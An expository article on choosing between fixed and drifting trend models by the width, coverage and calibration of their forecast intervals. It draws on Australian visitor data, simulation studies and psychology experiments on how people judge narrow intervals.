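# Choosing between trend models by their forecast intervals: width, coverage and calibration

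## What a forecast interval claims

A forecast interval is a range that should contain a future observation with a stated probability. A forecaster might expect a city to have 510,000 inhabitants in 2035, with a 90% interval from 480,000 to 545,000. Economists, demographers and many others publish such ranges because a single figure doesn't show how far off it may be, and errors in either direction usually do harm. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) gives the example of a sales manager deciding how much stock to make, who would tie up money in inventory by making too much and lose sales by making too little.

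Forecast intervals for yearly records usually come from a trend model, which is fitted to the past record and describes how a quantity changes over time and how uncertain its future values are. Several trend models can fit the same record about equally well and agree on the rate of growth, yet give intervals of very different widths. Choosing among them requires knowing exactly what each interval means.

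### Two trend models for one record

The data set *austa* gives the number of international visitors to Australia each year from 1980 to 2015, taken from a national visitor survey. The 2015 figure is about 6.9 million, which matches the figure in the Australian Trade Minister's *Overseas visitors break tourism records* (2016). Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos fit two trend models to these data in *Stochastic and deterministic trends*, a section of their forecasting textbook.

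Their fixed trend is a straight line whose slope never changes. Visitor numbers scatter around the line, and a year above it tends to bring another year above it, but the count always heads back:

yₜ = 0.42 + 0.17t + nₜ, where nₜ = 1.11nₜ₋₁ − 0.38nₜ₋₂ + eₜ

Here yₜ is the count in millions, t numbers the years from 1980, nₜ is the distance from the line and eₜ is the new shock in year t. Their drifting trend has no line to return to. Each year's count starts from the previous year's, adds the average growth and a new shock, and the shock stays in the level for good:

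yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + 0.17 + eₜ + 0.30eₜ₋₁

Fitted to the same 36 observations, both models put growth at 0.17 million visitors a year, and their typical shocks are nearly the same size (a standard deviation of about 0.17 million for the fixed trend and 0.18 million for the drifting one). For 2016, one year past the end of the record, the two 90% intervals are almost equally wide, at roughly 0.6 million. For 2025, the fixed trend's interval is about 1.0 million wide, centred on 8.3 million, and the drifting trend's is about 2.4 million wide, centred on 8.6 million. The widths differ because shocks accumulate in the drifting trend and fade in the fixed one. These widths treat the fitted coefficients as exact, and allowing for error in them would widen both intervals.

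The terms for comparing such models are few, and it pays to keep them apart.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trend model | A rule, fitted to a past record, for how a quantity changes and how uncertain its future values are | The fixed trend for visitors |
| Forecast origin | The last date whose data the forecast may use | 2015 |
| Horizon | The number of years from the forecast origin to the year forecast | Ten, for 2025 |
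| Stated level | The probability that an interval claims | 90% |
| Width | Upper limit minus lower limit; forecasters call a forecast with narrow intervals sharp | 8.8 − 7.8 = 1.0 million |
| Coverage | The share of forecast intervals that contained the value later observed | 17 of 20 intervals: 85% |
| Calibration | Agreement between the probabilities a model states and how often the events occur | 90% intervals that hold about nine outcomes in ten, 50% intervals that hold about five |

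A forecast for 2025 is incomplete without an origin. A one-year forecast made in 2024 has a much narrower interval than a ten-year forecast made in 2015, which is why Chatfield insists on giving both the origin and the horizon. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos write in *The statistical forecasting perspective* that, in most situations, the range of possible values shrinks as the event comes closer.

Stated level and coverage are easy to confuse because both are percentages and they should be equal. The forecaster chooses the stated level in advance. Coverage is the share of many intervals that turn out to contain the outcome, so it can only be measured afterwards. The two can differ widely. Free Range Stats' *Forecast Combination* (2016) cites a study in which intervals with a stated level of 95% contained the outcome only between 71% and 87% of the time.

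The stated level also applies to one year at a time, so the chance that ten yearly 90% intervals contain all ten outcomes is below 90%. If hits and misses were independent from year to year, that chance would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. The true figure is higher because a shock in one year usually carries into the next. Chatfield makes the same point about monthly sales and notes that a region meant to hold a whole set of future values needs its own, more specialised calculation.

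### The line and the scatter around it

Many statistical packages can draw two bands around a fitted trend, and people regularly test the wrong one. A trend interval is a range for the underlying trend line. A forecast interval is a range for a single future observation, so it also has to include the scatter of observations around the line.

For a straight line with independent, normally distributed scatter the difference comes down to one term:

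trend interval = centre ± k·s·√c

forecast interval = centre ± k·s·√(1 + c)

Here s is the estimated standard deviation of the scatter, k is a multiplier that depends on the stated level, and c measures how uncertain the line's position is at that date. The 1 under the root accounts for the scatter itself. With 30 yearly observations, k is about 1.7 for a 90% interval. In the middle of the record c is 1/30, so the trend interval reaches only 0.31s either side of the line, while the forecast interval reaches 1.73s. At the two ends of the record they reach 0.61s and 1.81s.

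The trend interval is so thin that only about 10 of the 30 observations fall inside it, while the forecast interval contains 27 or 28. The low count doesn't indicate a problem with the model, because the trend interval's 90% refers to where the line is, not to where the observations fall.

The mismatch grows with more data. With 300 observations, the line's position is known so precisely that the trend interval contains only about one observation in ten, while the forecast interval still contains about nine in ten. GraphPad, which makes the statistics program Prism, explains to its users that the band around the line shows uncertainty about the line's position, and that with plenty of data most points should lie outside it.

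So when someone reports that a model's "90% band" missed most of the data, the first thing to check is which band they used. The error also runs the other way. A forecaster who publishes the trend interval as though it were a forecast interval will look impressively precise. Ten years past the end of that 30-year record, the trend interval reaches 0.93s either side and the forecast interval 1.94s, so the mislabelled range is less than half as wide as it should be. (With a drifting trend the two ranges can lie much closer together, since the shocks move the trend itself.)

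Statisticians mostly reserve "confidence interval" for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the slope of a line. The fixed trend for Australia's visitors has an estimated slope of 0.171 million a year with a standard error of 0.009, which gives a 90% confidence interval of about 0.156 to 0.186. That range is for the growth rate, not for future visitor counts. Yet Chatfield notes that Granger and Newbold, in a 1986 work, use "confidence interval" for forecasts too, and a lecture note on trend models, SMU's *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals of Deterministic Trend Models*, uses "prediction confidence interval". The label therefore matters less than whether the calculation included the scatter.

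The forecast interval is also more fragile than the estimate of the line. With a large enough sample, the estimate of the line holds up fairly well even when the errors do not follow a normal distribution, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Using Statistics*. A larger sample does not protect the forecast interval in this way, because the interval depends directly on the shape of the scatter. If extreme years occur more often than they would under a normal distribution, the interval's limits can be wrong however long the record is, even if the line is in the right place.

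### What "credible" adds

A Bayesian model starts from priors, probability distributions that the modeller sets for the unknown quantities (such as the slope or the size of the shocks) before using the record. Fitting the model to the record updates these distributions. A credible interval is a range that contains an unknown quantity with a stated probability under the updated distribution. When the unknown quantity is a future observation, the range is a predictive credible interval, the Bayesian form of the forecast interval. When it is the trend line, the range is a Bayesian trend interval, and most observations can fall outside it for the same reason as before. The label "90% credible interval" on a chart could refer to either.

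A Bayesian 90% credible interval can be read more directly, as a range that has a 90% probability of containing the 2025 count, given the model, the priors and the record. For a 90% confidence interval for the slope, the percentage describes the method. If someone computed an interval from each of many records drawn from the same process, about 90% of those intervals would contain the true slope.

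Lecture notes from Duke University derive the predictive credible interval for a straight-line model, and it has the same form as the forecast interval above, including the 1 under the root. With a reference prior, which is designed to add as little information as possible, the centre is the ordinary least-squares line and the limits match the classical ones exactly. An informative prior shifts the centre and changes the width. Calling an interval "credible" therefore doesn't mean that it is wider, more cautious or more trustworthy than another.

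It also keeps the condition "given this model", which can leave the stated probability far from the actual coverage. If visitor numbers really followed the drifting trend fitted above, the fixed trend's 90% interval for 2025 would contain the outcome a little under half the time. If they followed the fixed trend, the drifting trend's 90% interval would contain the outcome more than 99% of the time. Each interval is correct under its own model, and a Bayesian calculation with either model would still give 90%. Classical intervals have the same weakness because the usual method, as Chatfield describes it, computes them as if the best-fitting model were the true one. A Bayesian can soften the condition by spreading probability over several models, but the result is still conditional on the list of models and the weights the modeller gave them.

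Some Bayesians would object to checking a credible interval by its hit rate. They would argue that the interval expresses a degree of belief given the evidence, and that 2025 happens only once, so a long run of repeated 2025s is irrelevant. This objection has some force for a parameter such as a slope, because a credible interval need not have the coverage that a confidence interval aims for, and nobody can observe the true slope.

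This argument is much weaker for future observations, because we eventually see them. The Bayesian model also implies a hit rate. If it gives each of 40 future values a 90% probability of falling inside its interval, the expected number of hits under the model is 40 × 0.9 = 36. This holds even if the outcomes depend on one another, because expected values still add, although dependence makes the actual count vary more. A count of 25 hits would therefore be unlikely under the model, which is troubling even on a Bayesian view of probability.

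Calibration also matters in practice, because people use stated probabilities as odds when they set reserves, size a power station or decide when to hire. If events with a stated probability of 90% happen 70% of the time, those decisions go wrong three times as often as planned, even if the 90% was a coherent degree of belief. A Bayesian model's intervals are guaranteed to have the right coverage only on average over the situations that the model and its priors describe, in the proportions they describe. Only outcomes can show whether the actual record belongs among those situations.

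### One outcome proves little

Tourism Research Australia's *Year ending December 2025* gives 8.3 million trips for 2025, ten years after the last observation in the visitor record. That count is inside both 90% intervals and almost exactly at the centre of the narrow one, which comes from the fixed trend, but this alone doesn't show that the fixed trend is the better model.

Both models did much worse in the years in between. In 2016, the first forecast year, the survey counted 7.6 million visitors, according to CAMD's *Tourism Research Australia 2016*, a notice from an association of museum directors. Both one-year intervals had upper limits near 7.4 million. The 2025 figure is 5% below the 2019 level, which puts 2019 at about 8.7 million, above both upper limits (the higher was about 8.4 million). In 2021, when the pandemic had closed the border, both models had lower limits of around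 7 million, but CEIC's *Australia Visitors & Residents Arrivals*, which uses a different count of arrivals, shows about 0.25 million. Someone who checked only one year would have rejected both models in 2016 but kept both in 2025.

A single check is weak evidence. Suppose one model's 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time, a rival's contain it only 70% of the time, and before any data each model is equally likely to be the calibrated one. If the first model's interval contains the outcome, the probability that it is the calibrated one rises from 50% to 56%. If its interval misses, that probability falls to 25%, but even a perfectly calibrated model misses one time in ten. When both models' intervals contain the outcome or both miss it, as happened in all four of these years, knowing only whether they contained it does not help distinguish the models.

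How far an outcome falls outside an interval can matter more than whether it does. Neither model allows any realistic chance of a fall to 0.25 million, so 2021 is strong evidence that both leave out the possibility of a closed border. It provides almost no evidence about which model is better in ordinary years. Several outcomes forecast from one origin also provide less evidence than the same number of independent outcomes. Visitor numbers jumped past both models' limits in 2016 and were still above them in 2019, so those two misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

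## Why a narrow interval is not evidence of a better model

In early 2016, a forecaster could have calculated the widths of the two 90% intervals for Australia's 2025 visitors, but nobody could check either interval until there was a count for 2025. Width depends only on the forecast, while calibration also depends on the outcomes. A narrow interval therefore shows that a model includes little uncertainty, but not whether it should include more.

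A forecaster can also easily narrow an interval by leaving out a source of uncertainty. Suppose the error in a ten-year population forecast for a city has two independent sources. Ordinary ups and downs contribute a standard deviation of 12,000 people, and error in the estimated growth rate contributes 16,000 by the tenth year. The variances of independent errors add, so the total standard deviation is √(12,000² + 16,000²) = 20,000. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the 90% interval is about 66,000 people wide.

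If the forecaster treats the estimated growth rate as exact, the standard deviation falls to 12,000 and the width to about 39,500. The fitted line doesn't change, so the central forecast and the fit to past data stay the same. But the interval, still labelled 90%, now contains the outcome only about 68% of the time. Assuming that shocks fade instead of accumulating also narrows the interval, whether or not the assumption is true.

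Some intervals are narrow because the forecaster has better information. Users rightly want those intervals, but they can't identify them by width.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

Statisticians mostly prefer the sharpest forecast among those that are calibrated, a rule from *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007).

Their simulation shows why a forecaster needs both halves of the rule. In each round, it draws a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. In weather forecasting, μ would be everything anyone could know about the current state of the atmosphere. Four imaginary forecasters each issue a distribution before the outcome appears.

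- The ideal forecaster sees μ and issues exactly the distribution that nature uses.
- The climatological forecaster ignores μ and issues the long-run distribution every time. It has mean 0 and variance 2, of which 1 comes from μ and 1 from the scatter around it.
- The unfocused forecaster sees μ, but blends the right distribution in equal parts with a copy shifted one unit up or down at random. The centre is therefore always half a unit off.
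- Hamill's forecaster, named after the meteorologist who devised the example, hands each task at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are half a unit too high, another's are half a unit too low, and the last one's have the right centre but a variance of 1.69 instead of 1.

We can add a half-spread forecaster to the four in the original study. This forecaster sees μ, as the ideal forecaster does, but reports a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1. The resulting 90% interval is 2 × 1.645 × 0.5 = 1.64 wide. It contains the outcome only when the outcome is within 0.82 of μ, which happens about 59% of the time.

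| Forecaster | Average width of 90% intervals | Outcomes inside them |
|---|---|---|
| Half-spread | 1.64 | 59% |
| Ideal | 3.29 | 90.0% |
| Hamill's | 3.62 | 89.5% |
| Unfocused | 3.68 | 90.1% |
| Climatological | 4.65 | 90.7% |

The figures for the original four forecasters come from 10,000 simulated rounds, and the half-spread row follows from the normal distribution.

Ranking these forecasters by width would select the half-spread forecaster, whose "90%" intervals miss four outcomes in ten. Coverage alone would not be enough to rank the other four. Gneiting and colleagues also checked all other probability levels by recording where each outcome fell in its forecast distribution, and all four passed. They found this disconcerting because forecast evaluation had relied heavily on that check.

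The climatological interval is 4.65 wide and the ideal one 3.29. Both contain 90% of outcomes, and the ideal interval is narrower only because its forecaster sees μ. The half-spread forecaster has the same information as the ideal one but reports half the spread, which gives an interval 1.64 wide. Nobody could tell from the widths alone that extra knowledge explains the narrowing from 4.65 to 3.29 but not from 3.29 to 1.64.

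### When a narrower interval does count

A narrower interval is an advantage when both models are calibrated and forecast the same quantity for the same year, from the same forecast origin and at the same stated level. It then rules out more possibilities without missing the outcome more often.

Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at the Stateline wind energy centre, on the border between Oregon and Washington. The persistence method uses the latest observed speed as its forecast, with the spread of its 19 most recent errors as the uncertainty. The autoregressive method extrapolates from the site's recent record. The regime-switching method also uses readings from two weather towers elsewhere in the region and changes its equations depending on the state of the atmosphere.

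Over 5,136 forecasts in 2003, the 90% intervals had these coverages and average widths:

| Method | Coverage | Average width (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 89.2% | 7.51 |
| Autoregressive | 90.4% | 6.55 |
| Regime-switching | 88.4% | 5.31 |

The regime-switching method has the narrowest intervals but also the lowest coverage, so its intervals may be somewhat too narrow. The shortfall in coverage is too small to explain the difference in width, though. If the errors are roughly normal, raising coverage from 88.4% to 90% would require intervals about 5% wider, which would increase the width from 5.31 to about 5.6, still well below 6.55. The method's central forecasts were also closer to the outcomes, with an average error of 1.34 metres per second against 1.53 for the autoregressive method and 1.61 for persistence, as we would expect if its intervals were narrow because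 it used better information.

Yearly records are rarely long enough to judge coverage this firmly. Five thousand forecasts are enough to estimate it to within about a percentage point. With 20 independent yearly forecasts, a perfectly calibrated model's 90% intervals will usually contain 16 to 20 of the outcomes, and so will those of many miscalibrated models.

Correct average coverage can also hide a flaw that makes intervals narrower. Gneiting and colleagues construct forecasts that are calibrated on average and yet sharper than the ideal forecaster's. As an illustration, suppose that half of all years are turbulent, with outcomes scattered around a known centre with a standard deviation of 2, and half are calm, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The ideal 90% intervals are 6.58 wide in turbulent years and 1.64 wide in calm ones, or 4.11 on average. Another forecaster understates the difference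 between turbulent and calm years and issues intervals 5.23 and 2.61 wide. These contain 81% of outcomes in turbulent years and 99% in calm ones. Overall coverage is still 90%, but the average width is 3.92, narrower than the ideal average.

Intervals that are too narrow in turbulent years are unreliable when users most need them. A narrower average width therefore counts in a model's favour only if coverage holds up in different kinds of situation as well as overall. For trend models, the most important division is by horizon, since a model whose intervals are too wide for next year and too narrow for year ten can look calibrated when coverage is pooled across horizons.

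Examples like this are why Gneiting and colleagues describe the link between sharpness and ideal forecasting as a conjecture. They prove only a limited version, that a calibrated forecaster who issues the same distribution every time cannot have a smaller variance than the ideal forecaster has on average.

### A recent test: forecasting replication results

Psychologists sometimes repeat a published experiment in many laboratories at once, and it helps to know beforehand what each laboratory is likely to find. In *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested four models that make such forecasts from a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies. Two of the models adjust for study characteristics, such as the age of the infants tested, and two don't. One model in each pair corrects for publication bias, the tendency of significant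 results to be published more often than others.

They ran the models through 81 simulated scenarios, varying the severity of publication bias, the number of earlier studies and two other features. In each scenario they recorded which model had the narrowest 95% intervals and which had coverage closest to 95%.

| Model | Narrowest intervals | Coverage closest to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for study characteristics, bias not corrected | 55 scenarios | 7 scenarios |
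| Adjusted for study characteristics, bias corrected | 26 | 18 |
| Not adjusted, bias not corrected | 0 | 20 |
| Not adjusted, bias corrected | 0 | 36 |

The two models that never had the narrowest intervals had the best coverage in 56 of the 81 scenarios. Li and colleagues conclude that the model with the narrowest intervals most often owed this to undercoverage, not greater precision. These intervals came from a method that smooths the spread of earlier results. With conventional intervals, which assume a bell-shaped spread, a different model was narrowest most often, in 52 scenarios, but had the best coverage in only 12.

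The tally, though, records which model came first but not by how much, and the two adjusted models had nearly identical widths. The corrected model covered more outcomes because its intervals were better centred. The uncorrected model forecast too high because it carried over the inflation in published results. An interval can therefore miss the outcome because it is too narrow or because its centre is wrong, and you cannot detect a wrong centre from the width.

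A narrow interval can also be the calibrated one. Li and colleagues used the models to forecast 104 estimates from ManyBabies 1, a project that tested whether infants prefer the sing-song speech adults use with babies. The adjusted and corrected model had the narrowest intervals, at 2.15 standard deviations wide, and they contained 95.2% of the estimates. Without the bias correction, the intervals were 2.65 wide and contained only 88.5%.

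Even here, the model with the narrowest intervals didn't have the most accurate central forecasts. They were off by 0.49 on average, compared with 0.28 for the model that corrected for bias but didn't adjust for study characteristics. That model's intervals were slightly wider, at 2.32, and had 99% coverage. Gneiting and colleagues' rule favours the model with narrower intervals, but someone who cared mostly about the central forecast would choose the other.

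The rule of choosing the sharpest calibrated model gives no answer when no model is calibrated. Suppose one model's 90% intervals contain 80% of outcomes, and a rival's intervals are 50% wider and contain 85%. Choosing the rival because its coverage is closer to 90% ignores the extra width, while choosing the first model because its intervals are narrower favours the model that misses more often. The choice depends on how much extra width is acceptable to avoid a miss, and scores that combine width and misses specify that trade-off.

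ManyBabies 4, which tested whether infants prefer characters who help others to characters who hinder them, came close to this situation. With the smoothing method, all four models had 95% intervals between 2.62 and 2.68 wide, and each model's intervals contained only 28 or 29 of the 33 estimates. The conventional intervals of the two adjusted models contained all 33, but they were 6.3 and 9.6 wide. Intervals that wide allow for effects of several standard deviations in either direction, so they are of little use to a laboratory deciding how many infants to recruit. Applied strictly, the rule would still select the 6.3-wide intervals, the narrowest that didn't clearly fail.

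Picking a model with intervals of middling width is no safer than picking the one with the narrowest. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined weekly forecasts from many teams, and its combined 95% intervals tended to rank near the middle of the teams' intervals in width. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, point out that this limits the influence of teams with extreme intervals, but is a drawback if wider intervals would have been better calibrated. The combined intervals for deaths did tend to be too narrow.

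### Why readers still favour narrow intervals

A very wide interval can be right and still useless, so people sometimes prefer a narrow one that is wrong. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) asked participants to rank estimates of uncertain quantities. In one case, the estimates for the number of United Nations member countries in 1987 were "140–150" and "50–300". Participants were told that the correct answer was 159, which only the wide estimate contained, yet 90% preferred the narrow one. Yaniv and Foster explain such choices as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, in which people accept some error in return for a more informative estimate.

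This preference is defensible, because the narrow estimate missed by only 9 and neither estimate came with a stated probability that it could fail to meet. This changes once a forecaster attaches "90%" to a range, because users may then rely on that figure.

Later experiments found a mistake that is harder to defend. In *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals are more likely*, Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues showed people two forecasts from different teams of climate scientists, such as a temperature rise of 1.1 to 6.4°C and one of 2.2 to 5.4°C. The narrow range lies entirely inside the wide one, so it cannot be more likely to contain the outcome. Yet only about 40% of participants chose the wide forecast when asked which was more likely or more certain to be correct. Across all the questions in the experiments that offered three answers, 45% treated the narrow interval as more certain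 and 26% the wide one.

Participants also rated the team with the narrow interval as slightly more expert, with averages of 3.3 to 3.5 on a scale from 1 (definitely the wide team) to 5 (definitely the narrow team). This inference has some basis, since people who know more can often be more precise, as the ideal forecaster can, but it fails when someone is precise without knowing more. In experiments by Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, students compared two fictional financial advisers who gave probabilities that stocks would rise, one reasonably well calibrated and the other overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, whose confidence also affected how knowledgeable he or she seemed to them.

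Timing makes this worse because a forecaster gets credit for being informative as soon as the audience hears the forecast, but credit for accuracy only after the outcome (Yaniv and Foster, 1997, *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*). For a ten-year trend forecast, the outcome is ten years away, and by then the forecaster may have moved on or replaced the model. Yaniv and Foster suspect that this delay encourages people to give ranges that are too narrow. When they asked participants for 95% intervals on general-knowledge questions, the intervals contained the answer 43% of the time. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) puts the typical figure for people's 90% intervals at about 50%.

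These experiments used students and online participants judging fictional advisers or isolated questions, so they are only indirect evidence about analysts choosing among trend models. They also do not show that audiences punish honesty about uncertainty. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who earned money for accurate predictions of sports results, COVID-19 deaths or other people's preferences. In 11 of the 12 studies, participants followed advice at least slightly more often when it came with an interval, and in the sports studies the gain was about 3 percentage points. Using a 95% interval instead of a narrower 75% one made no difference.

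But each participant in those studies saw a single adviser, whereas an analyst comparing trend models sees several ranges side by side, as the participants in the climate experiments did. Løhre and colleagues mention a related experiment in which most people judged a wide interval with a 90% probability to be more certain than a narrow one with a 50% probability, so a stated probability can correct the impression that width gives. When two trend models both state 90%, the stated probabilities don't distinguish them. Printing each model's coverage in test forecasts next to its interval width would give the analyst percentages to compare.

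## Find out where each model's width comes from

An analyst can often work out which sources of uncertainty a model's intervals leave out by reading the model's formula and the software's documentation before running any test forecasts. Low coverage in those tests doesn't show which sources are missing.

### Four sources of uncertainty

A forecast from a trend model can miss for four reasons, which R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow*, a repost of an article by Hyndman, lists:

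- New shocks will arrive. A weak currency or a large sporting event will move visitor numbers in years that nobody has observed yet.
- The forecaster estimated the parameters from a limited record, so the growth rate of 0.17 million visitors a year is itself uncertain.
- The model may be the wrong one for the past record.
- The pattern may change after the record ends, as it did when the pandemic closed Australia's border.

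Most time-series software bases the width of its intervals only on new shocks. Regression software usually includes the error in the estimated line as well, as Free Range Stats' *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) points out. The default intervals in Prophet, Facebook's forecasting package, allow for future changes in the trend, which most other packages ignore, but not for error in the estimated seasonal pattern (*Uncertainty Intervals*, Prophet documentation).

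| Calculation | New shocks | Estimated parameters | Choice of model | Change of pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line regression | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| R's standard ARIMA forecasts | Yes | No | No | No |
| R's function for a random walk with drift | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Prophet, default settings | Yes | No | No | Yes, if future slope changes resemble past ones |

(R is a free statistics program, and ARIMA is the family of time-series models that supplied both visitor models.)

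The two R rows can describe the same model, because a random walk with drift is an ARIMA model and either function can fit it. R-bloggers plots both sets of intervals for the same simulated record of 50 observations, forecast 40 steps ahead. By the last step, the function that accounts for uncertainty in the growth rate gives an interval about a third wider than the other.

Choosing the model from the data also lowers coverage. Free Range Stats simulated 10,000 series of 100 observations from one ARIMA model, fitted each on the first 90 observations and forecast the last ten. When the fitting function was given the true form of the model and only had to estimate its coefficients, the 80% and 95% intervals fell just short of their stated levels. When an automatic procedure also had to pick the form, coverage was noticeably lower, and the shortfall grew with the horizon. The suspected cause,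 according to the article, is that the procedure sometimes chose the wrong amount of differencing, which determines whether the trend is fixed or drifting. The test was an easy one, because the right model was always among the candidates and the process never changed.

Chatfield describes a more severe example from the statistician David Draper, who assessed ten economic models for forecasting the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. The models' forecasts often differed widely, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper attributed only about 20% of the total forecast variance to the uncertainty that remains after choosing a model. Interval width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so an interval from a single model would have been about 45% as wide (√0.2 ≈ 0.45) as one based on the total variance. The oil price is an extreme case, but every interval from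 a single model leaves out the uncertainty about which model to use.

### The variance of the two basic trends

The width from the first two sources, new shocks and estimated parameters, can be calculated exactly. The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry do this for the simplest fixed and drifting trends. Below, T is the number of past years, h is the horizon and s² is the variance of the yearly disturbance.

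For a fixed trend whose scatter is independent from year to year, the forecast error has three parts:

1. The forecast year will have its own scatter around the line, with variance s².
2. The line's height in the middle of the record is uncertain. It is an average of T observations, so its variance is s²/T.
3. The slope is uncertain, with variance 12s²/T³. The forecast year lies T/2 + h years from the middle of the record, and the slope error grows in proportion to that distance, so its variance is 12s²(T/2 + h)²/T³.

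Adding the three parts and multiplying out gives the formula in Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*:

fixed trend: variance = s²(1 + 4/T + 12h/T² + 12h²/T³)

For a drifting trend, the forecast starts from the last observation and adds h years of average growth. Between the origin and the forecast year, h new shocks arrive and all of them stay, which contributes hs². The estimated growth rate is the average of T yearly changes, so its variance is s²/T. The forecast multiplies that error by h and its variance by h², which contributes h²s²/T:

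drifting trend: variance = hs²(1 + h/T)

With 30 past years and s = 1, a 90% interval is 3.29 times the square root of the variance:

| Years ahead | Fixed trend, shocks only | Fixed trend, with estimated parameters | Drifting trend, shocks only | Drifting trend, with estimated parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 10.4 | 12.0 |
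| 20 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 14.7 | 19.0 |
| 25 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 16.4 | 22.3 |

(These widths use the normal multiplier. The slightly larger one that suits a 30-year record would add about 3% to each.)

At one year the models' intervals are almost the same width. The fixed trend's is slightly wider because that model has to estimate a whole line. At ten years the drifting trend's interval is more than three times as wide as the fixed trend's, almost entirely because its shocks accumulate.

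The table also shows when it is safe to ignore uncertainty in the estimated parameters. R Documentation's *Forecast from ARIMA fits* warns that R's standard errors leave this uncertainty out and cites a textbook's view that the effect is small. The effect is small for next year's forecast, where a drifting trend's 90% interval that ignores uncertainty in the growth rate still contains the outcome about 89% of the time. At twenty years, that falls to about 80%, even if the model is exactly right.

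Both visitor intervals left out the uncertainty in the estimated coefficients. We can estimate its effect from the standard errors in *Stochastic and deterministic trends*. Ten years ahead, including it would widen the drifting trend's 90% interval from about 2.4 million to nearly 2.8 million, and the fixed trend's from 1.0 million to roughly 1.3 million.

### Does the difference disappear in the long run?

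Without estimation error, a drifting trend's forecast variance grows in proportion to the horizon and a fixed trend's doesn't grow at all. *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals* (Sampson, 1991) showed that once the parameters are estimated, both variances grow with the square of the horizon, because of a 12h²/T³ term for the fixed trend and an h²/T term for the drifting one. In both models, a small error in the growth rate causes an error in the level that gets bigger every year and, far enough ahead, exceeds all the other forecast errors.

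The choice of trend still matters at long horizons, even though both intervals grow at the same rate. For a fixed T and the same s in both models, the drifting trend's forecast variance approaches T²/12 times the fixed trend's as the horizon grows. With 30 past years that ratio is 75, so the drifting trend's interval ends up almost nine times as wide.

Clements and Hendry also object that Sampson's result holds only if the record length T stays fixed while the horizon h goes to infinity. If T grows with h, however slowly, the drifting trend's variance eventually becomes far larger than the fixed trend's. With 30 years of data and a 30-year horizon, the 90% interval is 4.6 wide for the fixed trend and 25.5 for the drifting trend. With 100 years of data and a 100-year horizon, the widths are 3.7 and 46.5.

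A forecaster with a single record and a fixed horizon can mostly ignore this dispute over limits, because T and h are known and the formulas give the width directly. Sampson's warning still matters in practice. In a drifting trend, the uncertain growth rate contributes as much variance as the shocks once the horizon equals the length of the record, and a 25-year forecast from a 30-year record is close to that point.

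### The same record gives each model a different s

The widths above set s = 1 for both models for convenience, but the two models will generally estimate different values of s from the same record. In the fixed trend, s measures scatter around a line, while in the drifting trend it is the standard deviation of the yearly changes. In *Notes on the random walk model*, Nau calls the drifting trend's resulting one-year error the really important parameter, because the later widths follow from it by a square-root rule.

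Suppose the record really scatters around a fixed line with s = 1. Each yearly change then contains the scatter of two years, this year's and last year's, so its variance is 2 and the drifting trend's s is about 1.4. Now suppose instead that the record really drifts, with yearly shocks of 1. A straight line fitted to 30 such years leaves scatter of about 1.5, because the record wanders away from any line. (The visitor models had nearly equal values of s because the fixed trend there also allowed a high year to bring another high year.)

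Clements and Hendry also derive how large each model's forecast errors would really be when the other model is true. With their formulas, one can compare the 90% interval that an analyst would calculate from the wrong model with the width that the same central forecast would need in order to contain 90% of outcomes. For a 30-year record:

| Years ahead | Fixed-trend data, drifting model: calculated width | Width needed | Drifting data, fixed-trend model: calculated width | Width needed |
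|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 10.9 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| 20 | 26.9 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 21.8 |

At ten years, a drifting-trend model fitted to fixed-trend data gives an interval three times as wide as it needs to be, and a fixed-trend model fitted to drifting data gives one little more than a third as wide as it needs to be. Choosing the wrong trend harms the central forecast much less. On the fixed-trend data, the right model would need a width of 3.8, and an interval centred on the wrong model's forecast would need to be roughly 50% wider. On the drifting data, the right model would need 12.0, and the wrong centre would add roughly 20%.

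Clements and Hendry point out that if the parameters are known and the data follow a fixed trend, a drifting model's actual forecast errors have twice the variance of the fixed-trend model's at every horizon. The drifting model starts from the last observation, so its error includes that year's scatter around the trend as well as the forecast year's. If the data drift, both models' error variances grow with the horizon. How fast actual errors grow therefore depends on the process that produced the data, whichever model the forecaster uses.

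### Wrong about growth in both directions

The same mistake affects the growth rates people quote from trend models. Clements and Hendry simulated 100-period records with growth of 2.5% per period and disturbances with a standard deviation of 5%. They generated data from each kind of trend, fitted both models to all of it, and compared the usual formula's standard error for growth with how much the growth estimates varied between records.

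| Data | Model | Standard error from the formula (percentage points) | Actual variation of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trend | Fixed trend | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Fixed trend | Drifting trend | 0.71 | 0.072 |
| Drifting trend | Drifting trend | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Drifting trend | Fixed trend | 0.043 | 0.51 |

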